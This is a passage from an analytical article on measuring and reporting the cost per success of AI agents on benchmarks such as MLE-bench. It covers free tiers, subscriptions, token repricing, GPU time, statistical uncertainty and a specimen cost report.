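- if the provider had served all the input from its cache, 2.282 × $0.03 + 0.017 × $0.28 = $0.07
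- if it had served none from its cache, 2.282 × $0.14 + 0.017 × $0.28 = $0.32

The true figure is probably near the lower end, because most of the tokens are cache reads, according to He and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $1.92 per run, so DeepSeek V4 Flash still cost at most a sixth as much when its tokens were priced. OpenCode had only the free version of MiMo-V2.5, so its price list has no paid rate to use for that model.

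Zero prices also distort average costs across models. He and colleagues report an average cost of $0.89 per run over the 369 runs with complete records, but 167 of those runs used the two free models. The other 202 cost $1.63 each on average, so a budget of $0.89 per run would cover only a little over half of the planned runs on paid models.

### A $100 subscription share and $890 of tokens

A subscription creates the opposite problem, because the user pays a fixed fee however many tokens each run consumes. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex translated a topology textbook into proofs that a computer can check. The loop is similar to that of machine-learning engineering, with a proof checker in place of model training. A script restarted Codex whenever it stopped, and Codex produced about 130,000 lines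 in two weeks.

Urban had a ChatGPT Pro subscription at $200 a month, so he puts the cost of the two weeks at about $100. He also ran ccusage every hour to estimate what the model calls would have cost without a subscription, and published three days of its readings. The running total begins at $1,918, climbs to $2,576, stays there for six readings, restarts at $475 and ends at $707.

Over the three days, the total rose by $890: $658 before the restart and $232 after it. Three days of the subscription cost about $20, so the tokens were worth roughly 45 times what Urban paid for them. At the same rate, two weeks of tokens would be worth about $4,000. Each thousand lines of proof then cost 77 cents at the subscription price, or about $31 at the value of the tokens.

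Adding $2,576 and $707 would be wrong because it would probably count $475 twice. The session file had grown too large for Codex to continue, so Urban restarted from a copy made on 18 December, and the $475 is probably the cost already recorded in that copy.

The table of readings is also probably missing four entries. Its heading covers 72 hours, but it contains only 68 readings, and the total jumps by $83 between the 60th and the 61st, when it normally rose by about $15 an hour. This gap does not affect the $890, which depends only on the readings before and after it.

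Urban wonders whether AI companies are fighting for subscribers or overcharging API customers. The gap alone can't answer that, because neither the subscription fee nor the list price shows what the computation cost OpenAI. But it does show how much two honest reports of the same work can differ. If Li and colleagues' $38,370 for Claude Code was also converted from subscription usage, they could have paid much less.

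Under a flat fee, the cost per success also depends on how much the user runs the agent. On a $200 monthly plan, a single successful run in a month costs $200, while 50 cost $4 each, even with the same agent and tasks. To apply either figure to their own work, readers need to know how much of the plan's allowance each run used.

### Small open models on MLE-bench Lite

Small open models can bring the list price close to zero. *Diversity over Scale* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, November 2026) tested whether five small models working together could replace a large one. The models have 8 to 12 billion parameters each, and each comes from a different company. Nananukul and Kejriwal called them all through OpenRouter and reported what the calls cost.

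Nananukul and Kejriwal's method, DiVE, improves one program over 200 rounds. In each round, all five models receive the best program so far, notes from the model that wrote it and a log of recent crashes. Each model then writes a new version. An evaluator runs the five versions on practice data, and the best one replaces the old program if it scores better. The ensemble therefore writes 1,000 programs per competition. Nananukul and Kejriwal also ran each of the five models and two larger ones alone for 200 rounds, with one new program per round.

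Each entry ran once on each of the 22 MLE-bench Lite competitions. The programs ran on a laptop with no GPU, so API calls made up nearly all of the cost. The last column is the average cost times 22, divided by the number of medals.

| Entry | Medals | Any-medal rate | API cost per competition | Cost per medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 8B | 3 | 13.6% | $0.25 | $1.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2 | 9.1% | $0.24 | $2.64 |
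| Ministral 8B | 3 | 13.6% | $0.39 | $2.86 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 3 | 13.6% | $0.41 | $3.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 9.1% | $0.39 | $4.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 9.1% | $0.58 | $6.38 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6 | 27.3% | $1.90 | $6.97 |
| Ensemble of five | 4 | 18.2% | $1.42 | $7.81 |

The ensemble has the highest cost per medal. Moving from Granite to the ensemble costs $25.74 more over the 22 competitions and adds one medal. Moving from Granite to Qwen 122B costs $36.30 more and adds three, or $12.10 per added medal. The ensemble is on the Pareto frontier but below its convex hull, because a buyer could split the competitions between Granite and Qwen 122B and expect about five medals for the same money.

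A difference of one medal could change much of this ranking. When the systems are ordered by medal count, each is within one medal of the next, except for a larger gap between the ensemble and Qwen 122B. If Gemma had won one more medal, its cost per medal would have been $1.76 and it would have replaced Granite at the top. If Qwen 122B had won one fewer, its cost per medal would have been $8.36, higher than the ensemble's.

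Even the gap between Granite's three medals and Qwen 122B's six could be luck. Qwen 122B won medals in four competitions where Granite did not, and Granite won one where Qwen 122B did not. If the two were equally likely to win each of those five, a split of 4–1 or 5–0 in either direction would occur 38% of the time.

Each entry's medal count also includes two medals that required no improvement to the starting program. All eight entries started from the same program in each competition, which one of the models had usually written beforehand. In two competitions, on the properties of materials and on detecting insults, that program was already good enough for a medal, and all eight entries won one. Gemma and both Llama models won no other medals. Preparing the starting programs cost about $0.08 per competition, so submitting them without running the 200 rounds would have won two medals for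 $1.76, or $0.88 each, the lowest cost per medal.

Measuring how much error an agent removes uses more of the evidence than counting medals. On the test data, the ensemble removed an average of 38.1% of the starting program's error, compared with 41.4% for Qwen 122B, 27.6% for Qwen 9B and 13.7% for Granite. Nananukul and Kejriwal divide the cost of the 200 rounds by this improvement. Each percentage point cost 1.2 cents with Qwen 9B, 1.3 cents with Granite, 3.5 cents with the ensemble and 4.4 cents with Qwen 122B. The ensemble is therefore better value than Qwen 122B by this measure, though worse value by medals. But it cost 3.5 times as much as Qwen 9B alone and did not beat it by a statistically significant margin. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not give Qwen 9B the same budget as the ensemble, so the ensemble's extra attempts may explain some of its gain.

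The claim that the ensemble matches Llama 3.3 70B at 5.2 times lower cost needs the same caution as ScienceFlow's cost to a first medal. It compares the cost of Llama's whole run with what the ensemble had spent when it first reached Llama's final score. A whole run cost $1.42 for the ensemble and $0.58 for Llama, so the ensemble was 2.4 times as expensive, though its final programs were usually much better.

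None of the entries comes close to the leading agents' medal rates. ScienceFlow's medal rate on Lite was 80.3%, and its reported cost of $0.46 per medal would be lower than any figure in the table even if doubled. But ScienceFlow usually had a GPU, which would cost $48 for 24 hours at $2 an hour, while the small models needed only a laptop.

### Other hosts and one's own GPU

The published costs of the small models are market prices, which do not simply follow model size. Within the ensemble, Gemma 3 12B used 2.65 million tokens per competition for $0.19, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B used 2.21 million for $0.37, more than twice as much per token.

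OpenCode warns that hosts configure the same open model differently, so performance and quality vary. A researcher who measures success with one host and takes the price from a cheaper one may therefore report a combination of success rate and price that neither host offers. Fees also make a small difference. OpenRouter's Standard plan charges 5.5% on credit purchases, which would raise the ensemble's $1.42 to $1.50 if the published figure excludes the fee.

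Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that small models fit on one consumer GPU. Whether running them that way saves money depends on how busy the GPU is:

cost per million tokens = cost of the GPU per hour / millions of tokens processed per hour

Excluding the starting programs, the ensemble used 12.4 million tokens per competition and cost $1.34, or about 11 cents per million tokens. An RTX PRO 6000 card like those in RSI Arena costs $0.61 an hour, excluding electricity, for an owner who uses it continuously. To match OpenRouter's prices, it would have to process 5.7 million tokens an hour, or nearly 1,600 a second. If the card were busy only a tenth of the time, the cost per token would be ten times as high. In a single run, the models are also idle while the laptop tests their programs.

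Someone who already owns the card might count only the electricity, which at 600 watts and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour comes to 9 cents an hour. About 230 tokens a second would then be enough. The ensemble also needs more memory than a single model, because its members total 45 billion parameters, or 90GB at two bytes per parameter. A consumer card would have to run them one at a time or use compressed weights.

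Besides price, another reason to run a model on one's own GPU is that the owner can keep private data in-house and repeat a run after every host has withdrawn the model.

### When to report zero

A reader with a small job may pay $0. ReproBench's agents averaged 48 messages per run. Someone with one task of that size could finish it in a day on OpenRouter's free plan, or in three days with Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a table gave only list prices, that person might reject a free agent that suits them.

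A free tier costs nothing only up to its usage limit. Suppose a 600-call run costs $10 at list price, and a user has 1,000 free calls a day and a month to finish. The free calls cover the first 50 runs. If the user pays list price for the rest, 60 runs cost $100 in total, or $1.67 each, and 1,000 runs cost $9,500, or $9.50 each. The average approaches the list price as the number of runs grows, so the free calls hardly matter to a company planning thousands of runs.

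List price is also the better choice for comparing agents. A provider may make a model free to attract users or collect data, and may end the offer at any time. If researchers ranked agents by the amount paid, an agent would jump to the top when an offer began and fall when it ended, even though the agent had not changed.

List prices change too, as Gemini 3.8 Flash's will in January, so readers need the token counts and the rate the researcher used. Google charges half the standard price for batch jobs, which don't need an immediate answer, and 1.8 times the standard price for priority service. An agent that must read each answer before its next step can make little use of the batch discount.

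Subscribers need to know how much of their weekly allowance a project like Urban's would use. His allowance ran out about half a day early in his first week on the plan and three days early in the second. He completed the two weeks of work on half of a $200 monthly fee, so a list price of $4,000 would wrongly suggest that most individuals couldn't afford the project.

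## How the cases differ, and what a fair cost report contains

Researchers who publish both success and spending count different things as spending. The table compares their choices in ten cases.

| Case | Price used | When counting stops | Failed runs | GPU cost | Runs per task | Usage published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReproBridge | List price | End of session | Counted | Left out | 3 | Total tokens |
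| BudgetMLAgent | $0 for Gemini, with list price beside it | End of run | Counted | Left out | 8 | None |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | List price on a stated date | End of run | Counted | Left out | Usually 1 | Tokens, in logs |
| MLE-bench leaderboard | None | Time limit | Counted in medal rate | Hardware and time limit only | 3 recommended | No tokens |
| MARS | List price, no cache discount | Time limit | Counted | Left out | 3 | Input and output tokens |
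| *ScienceFlow* | API price | First medal, or end of run if none | Counted in full | Left out | 3 | Some tokens |
| *Praxist* | Reduced list price; "dollar-equivalent" for Claude Code | End of run, often an unexplained stop | Counted | Left out | 1 | Tokens for Praxist only |
| ResearchGym | API charges | Spending or time limit | Counted | Estimated | 3 | Spending and hours |
| RSI Arena | API charges | Agent stops or budget runs out | None failed | GPU-hours, no price | 1 | GPU-hours |
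| DiVE (five small models) | OpenRouter price | End of 200 rounds | Counted | None used | 1 | Total tokens |

In every case with a dollar figure, the researchers included the cost of failed runs, so an unreliable agent doesn't look cheap merely because its failures were left out. None of the headline totals includes the cost of developing the agent or the pay of the people who ran it, and most also leave out the cost of GPUs.

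### Which choices can change the order

The choices in the table can change a ranking because they affect some agents more than others.

GPU time can change which agent is cheaper per medal, even when both use the same amount. In Google's comparison, API charges were $46 per medal for AIDE and $140 for the 24-hour MARS run, so on API charges alone AIDE costs about a third as much. Both agents also had an A100 for up to 24 hours. At $2 an hour, 24 hours of GPU time adds $48 to each run, which brings the cost per medal to $254 for AIDE and $252 for MARS. Above $1.96 an hour, MARS is cheaper because it wins more medals with the same GPU time.

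Counting spending only up to the first success can also change which agent looks cheaper. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs. Agent A spends $100 per run and, when it succeeds, finds its first good solution after $10. Agent B spends $60 per run and finds its first after $30. If researchers stop counting at the first success and count failed runs in full, A costs $35 per success and B costs $45. If they count all runs in full, A costs $125 per success and B costs $75.

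With BudgetMLAgent, putting a price on the free model was enough to make a run dearer than Claude's instead of cheaper.

Large cost gaps are harder to overturn. Praxist's runs could have used at most about 9,260 GPU-hours. Even if they used that many and Claude Code used none, GPU time would have to cost more than $4.19 an hour for Praxist to lose its lead in cost per medal.

### Prices fall while the best results cost more

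A cost figure also goes out of date. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated how the price of achieving a given benchmark score changed over time. They calculated what each model cost to run on three benchmarks by multiplying token counts from the research group Epoch AI's runs by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Their estimate used only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

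The price fell about fivefold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and about twelvefold on mock AIME mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified it also fell about fivefold, but that estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its 90% interval includes a price rise. Prices fell fastest for strong performance. The fall was 31-fold a year for models with the highest GPQA-Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for those with the lowest.

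Yet the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold each year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both can happen. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

At a fall of five- to tenfold a year, a six-month gap between two published agents would alone produce a two- to threefold difference in cost. The ScienceFlow paper appeared six months after the MARS paper, so part of its lower cost is probably due to its later date. The rate for machine-learning engineering is unknown, though, because two of the three benchmarks consist of questions with short answers and none involves training a model.

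Scores can also rise because of higher spending rather than better systems. On GPQA-Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that scores improved only about half as fast once they held the cost of running the benchmark constant. Higher spending may also explain some of the rise in MLE-bench medal rates, but readers can't check this from the leaderboard because it has no cost column.

### What an agent costs per hour of human work

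People also want to know whether agents are becoming cheaper than human engineers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) cautions that this is not how long an AI can work independently. It reports that time horizons grew about sixfold in nine months.

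Dividing an agent's cost on a task by the task's length gives an hourly cost that can be compared with an engineer's hourly pay. If this hourly cost rose as time horizons grew, agents would be managing longer tasks but becoming worse value. Analysts disagree about whether this is happening. Their estimates of the hourly cost range from a few per cent of an engineer's pay to over 100 per cent, depending on the method and the model.

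Much of the disagreement is about which cost to divide by the time horizon. Suppose an agent has a time horizon of two hours, but only if it may spend up to $12 on any one task. Dividing that limit by two hours gives $6 an hour. But the agent may need the full $12 only for a few eight-hour tasks, where its successes raise the estimated horizon. If it spends $2 when it completes a typical two-hour task, the cost is $1 an hour.

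The $1 figure leaves out failures. If half of the attempts at two-hour tasks fail and each failure costs $4, the cost per success is

(0.5 × $2 + 0.5 × $4) / 0.5 = $6

or $3 per hour of human work. This is the figure that matters to a buyer who will retry until the agent succeeds, provided that recognising a failure costs nothing.

A single hourly figure also doesn't show how performance changes with spending. In a note on measures of ability, METR (2026) says that agents typically do better than people at low spending and worse at high spending. An agent might therefore be good value for building a first working model but poor value for making the last improvement.

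### What token counts can and cannot correct

Praxist's bill shows how much repricing from token counts can change a reported cost. Its developers used DeepSeek's own rates for V4 Pro. *One Success Isn't Reliability* prices the same model at $0.20 per million cached tokens, $1.04 for uncached input and $2.08 for output. Those were the rates of the cheapest eligible host on OpenRouter on 20 September 2026, after the researchers removed promotional discounts and excluded hosts that said they served compressed versions of the model.

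| | Tokens (billions) | Published cost | Cost at the OpenRouter rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 110.91 | $409 | $22,182 |
| Uncached input | 4.60 | $1,736 | $4,784 |
| Output | 1.11 | $909 | $2,309 |
| Total | 116.62 | $3,054 | $29,275 |

At these rates, Claude Code's $38,370 is only 1.3 times Praxist's bill, down from 12.6 times. Almost all of the increase in Praxist's bill comes from cached input, which costs 55 times as much. The new total is slightly too high because Praxist gave some work to a cheaper model. The recalculation doesn't make the published bill wrong, since DeepSeek did offer the lower prices. But a buyer who had to use another host would have saved far less than the paper's abstract suggests.

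Repricing also requires a price for each kind of token. Gundlach and colleagues had no historical prices for cached tokens, so they used current ones for SWE-bench Verified, where caching made up a significant part of the cost.

One model's token counts can't show what a different model would have cost, partly because models divide text into tokens differently. If one tokenizer averages four characters per token and another three, a million characters make 250,000 tokens for the first and 333,000 for the second. At equal prices per token, the second model would cost a third more. Counting characters as well would fix that problem, but models also behave differently. On the same software tasks, Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5. Most of a difference that large must come from how the agents worked.

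Old token counts also don't help much once a provider has withdrawn the model. A reader can still calculate what the run cost at the time, but nobody can repeat it, and finding the cost with a replacement model would require a new run. Open models have a milder version of this problem. Gundlach and colleagues found that the lowest price of some older models rose when cheap hosts stopped offering them. They excluded those increases from their trend, along with prices of zero, which they took to be promotions.

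### Spending before the measured run

Developers may spend a lot on an agent before anyone measures it. For example, HASTE, the agent in *Why Solve It Twice?*, reuses skills from earlier Kaggle competitions. Each skill is a short text note, such as advice on which model to try first for classifying text.

HASTE took 35 runs to win its 17 medals on MLE-bench Lite. It attempted all 22 competitions once and won nine medals. Its developers then ran it again on the 13 competitions where it had failed, and it won eight more. An ordinary user could not have chosen the same 13 competitions, because that required knowing the official results.

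It is also unclear how much the skills helped. Any agent gains from a second attempt, and the developers did not repeat the 13 competitions without skills for comparison. HASTE also had between 5 and 59 skills in each first attempt, so those attempts don't show how it performs without them. It won one medal in the ten first attempts with more than 30 skills, and eight in the 12 with fewer. The later competitions may have been harder, but these results are no evidence that extra skills improved a first attempt.

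In a separate, more encouraging experiment on eight competitions, HASTE won eight medals with the relevant skills and five with no skills, and used 284,000 output tokens per medal instead of 372,000. However, the relevant skills included notes from earlier attempts at the same competitions, which someone with a new dataset would not have.

The developers used a fixed-price Claude Code subscription, so the paper gives no dollar cost for building the skills. An invented example shows why one would be useful. With *F* for the development cost, *N* for the number of tasks the agent will attempt, *C* for the cost of a run and *R* for the success rate:

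cost per success = (*F*/*N* + *C*) / *R*

Suppose a run costs $20. An unprepared agent succeeds 40% of the time, so each success costs $50 on average. Spending $700 on preparation raises the success rate to 60%.

| Tasks | Development cost per task | Cost per success, prepared | Cost per success, unprepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $70.00 | $150.00 | $50.00 |
| 70 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 1,000 | $0.70 | $34.50 | $50.00 |

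Preparation triples the cost per success for a team with ten tasks and cuts it by 31% for a team with 1,000. Researchers can't know how many tasks a reader has, so they should report the preparation cost, *F*, separately and let the reader choose the number of tasks, *N*. If researchers release the skills for free, a new user's *F* may be close to zero, but a company with unusual data may have to pay to develop its own skills.

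### How much of a cost figure is luck

The same agent can also spend very different amounts on the same task. When Bai and colleagues ran agents four times on each software issue, the most expensive run typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, but some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same issue.

When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited files they had already worked on. Models also tended to use more tokens on the 100 issues that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi-K2, which suggests that some models are much worse at stopping when they can't solve an issue.

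Agents were poor at predicting their own token use. Their estimates had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were usually too low. A buyer therefore needs a spending limit as well as an average cost, and would benefit from knowing what the most expensive tenth of runs cost.

Cost per success varies because both the cost and the number of successes depend on chance. The two are often linked, since agents tend to spend more and succeed less often on hard tasks. The simplest way to account for this is the bootstrap, which treats the benchmark's tasks as a sample and repeatedly draws new samples from it.

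| Task | Cost of three runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| A | $3 | 3 |
| B | $6 | 3 |
| C | $9 | 2 |
| D | $15 | 1 |
| E | $27 | 0 |
| Total | $60 | 9 |

The cost per success is $60 / 9 = $6.67. Each new sample consists of five tasks picked at random, allowing repeats, with all three runs of each task kept together. For example, a sample of A, A, B, D and E costs $54 and has ten successes, or $5.40 per success, while a sample of B, C, D, E and E costs $84 and has six, or $14 per success. After 10,000 such samples, the middle 95% of the costs per success form the interval. To compare two agents, each sample should use the same tasks for both, so that an unusually easy sample helps them equally.

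Resampling tasks to estimate an interval for cost per success works poorly with only five tasks, and a low success rate makes it worse. ResearchGym's main agent succeeded on one main sub-task across five tasks. When five tasks are drawn with replacement, about 33% of samples leave out the task where it succeeded. The cost per success in those samples is infinite, so the 95% interval has no upper limit.

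Running an agent repeatedly on the same tasks is no substitute for testing it on more tasks. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports the usual three-run average and standard error, which give R&D-Agent a valid-submission rate of 77.27 ± 0.00% on the Lite competitions. The standard error is zero because the rate was the same in all three runs, but it doesn't measure how the rate would vary on other competitions. If the agent had failed on the same five of the 22 competitions each time, the standard error from the choice of competitions would still be about nine percentage points.

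A rough check on a ranking by cost per success is whether one more success would change the order. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) gave each of ten agents 18 trials at scientific research tasks. Muse Wonder had seven successes at $6.41 each, and GPT-5.6 Terra had eight at $6.45. One more success for the same total spending would have lowered Muse Wonder's figure to $5.61, so the order of these two is not meaningful. The order of GPT-5.6 Luna, at $1.38, and GPT-6 Astra, at $14.63, is secure. Luna would have cost $6.91 per success even with only one success, while Astra would have cost $10.57 even if it had succeeded in all 18 trials.

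### Paying for an agent that works every time

Cost per success counts solving two tasks half the time the same as solving one task every time. Thinkingbox, the benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, has 20 trials per task, which is enough to distinguish the two cases. The table shows five of the benchmark's 18 models, with their ranks in brackets.

| Model | Success rate | Tasks solved in all 20 trials | Cost per success | Cost per task solved in all 20 trials |
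|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 82 | $0.127 (1) | $9.76 (3) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | $0.131 (2) | $6.80 (1) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 16 | $0.142 (3) | $33.98 (9) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | $0.291 (8) | $7.45 (2) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | $0.475 (12) | $13.30 (4) |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded slightly less often than GPT-5.6-sol overall, but 78% of its successes came from tasks it solved every time, compared with 26% for GPT-5.6-sol. On their remaining tasks, GPT-5.6-sol averaged about 11 successes in 20 trials and Astra about five. A buyer who can detect failures and retry would therefore do better with GPT-5.6-sol. Astra is the better choice for someone who wants to hand over a fixed set of tasks and stop checking, once they have found out which tasks it can do.

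The paper gives two figures for the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 solved in all 20 trials. The 128 tasks make up 25.2% of the benchmark, but elsewhere the paper reports 30.6%. The higher figure would lower its cost per such task to about $5.60, so it ranks first on this measure either way. Its cost per success is 3% higher than GPT-5.6-sol's, but that gap is too small to trust because the standard error of each model's success rate is nearly as large, even before allowing for variation in cost.

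Running MARS 20 times on each of the 75 competitions would cost about $91,000 in API charges, at $60.50 a run, and use up to 36,000 GPU-hours. Three runs per competition give a rougher measure of consistency. ScienceFlow won 158 medals in 162 attempts at the 54 competitions where it won any, so it won medals in all three attempts at 50 to 52 of them. That is at least 67% of the full benchmark, close to its average medal rate of 70.2%. Counting only competitions with medals in all three runs would barely change ScienceFlow's cost per success but would greatly change GPT-5.6-sol's.

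### A specimen report for an imaginary agent

The table is a filled-in cost report for an invented agent that enters Kaggle competitions. The last column gives the extra work or money each line requires.

| Line | Entry | Reason to include it | Cost to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Scaffold version 2.1, a dated model version, medium reasoning effort | Changing any of these changes success and cost | Low |
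| Test | 40 competitions; success means at least a bronze medal | Cost per success has no meaning without the threshold | Low |
| Limits | 12 hours and $40 of API charges per run, both stated in the prompt | An agent may plan differently for a different budget | Low |
| Choice of submission | By the agent's own validation score, with no access to test scores | Test scores help an agent choose and tell it when to stop | Low |
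| Result | 54 successes in 120 runs (45%), with three runs per competition | Raw counts let readers check the rates | High |
| Consistency | 25 competitions won at least once, 12 won all three times | Buyers who can't retry need this | Low, given the repeats |
| Tokens | 48 million fresh input, 144 million cache writes, 3.6 billion cache reads, 36 million output | Readers can apply other prices | Low |
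| Prices per million tokens | $3 fresh input, $3.75 cache writes, $0.30 cache reads, $15 output; list prices on 1 December 2026 | Prices change, and promotions end | Low |
| API cost | $2,304 for whole runs, including failures | This is what a buyer would pay the provider | Low |
| GPU time | 1,200 A100-hours reserved, 840 of them in use; $2,400 at $2 an hour | Readers pay different rates and may be able to share idle GPUs | Moderate |
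| Cost per success | $43 for the API, $87 with GPUs; 95% interval for the total, $62 to $123 | The interval shows which differences to ignore | Low, given the runs |
| Interrupted runs | Four runs stopped by a provider outage, $48, not in the totals | Readers can add them back | Low |
| Development | 60 practice runs, $2,350, and about 200 hours of staff time | Readers can spread this over their own number of tasks | High |
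| Baseline | The same model in a plain retry loop with the same limits: 46 successes in 120 runs at $95 each | This shows what the scaffold adds | High |

The agent line has to name the scaffold as well as the model. In *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on writing tests that reproduce software bugs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 48.2% of tasks at 3.4 cents per task in one scaffold and 17.7% at 13.7 cents in another, so each success cost 11 times as much in the second. Which model is cheaper can also depend on the scaffold. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, GLM-5 cost less per task than Gemini-3-Flash in the researchers' own scaffold ($12.20 against $15.67) but twice as much in a simpler one ($54.90 against $27.44).

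Researchers who run agents on a subscription can still report a cost. *Multi-SWT-Bench* reports what the same usage would have cost through the API for the agents it ran on subscriptions. The amount actually paid could be listed beside that figure. *CLASHarness* lists dollars and tokens in adjacent columns and includes standard errors for the success rates, which takes little more space than a success rate alone. It gives no dollar figure for one model, but readers can still estimate the cost from the token count.

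METR recommends counting all costs, including the cost of running experiments, and telling the agent its budget. It also describes reporting how success changes with spending. A team could do this by grading saved solutions after the runs end, but that would be expensive for a competition with a slow or costly grader.

Token counts are easy to collect because the provider returns them with every call. Someone should still compare the total with the provider's invoice, a check that would have exposed the double counting on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. GPU use takes more effort to measure, since the team has to log when each job holds a GPU and when the GPU is computing. Development costs are hard to reconstruct later, so the team has to record them from the start.

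Repeats and baselines cost the most. In the specimen, the second and third runs of each competition account for about $3,100 of the $4,700 total, and the baseline costs another $4,400. If more competitions were available, the team could spend the same money on 120 competitions with one run each. That would reduce the standard error of the success rate from about 6.6 percentage points to 4.5, but without repeat runs the report could not include its consistency line.
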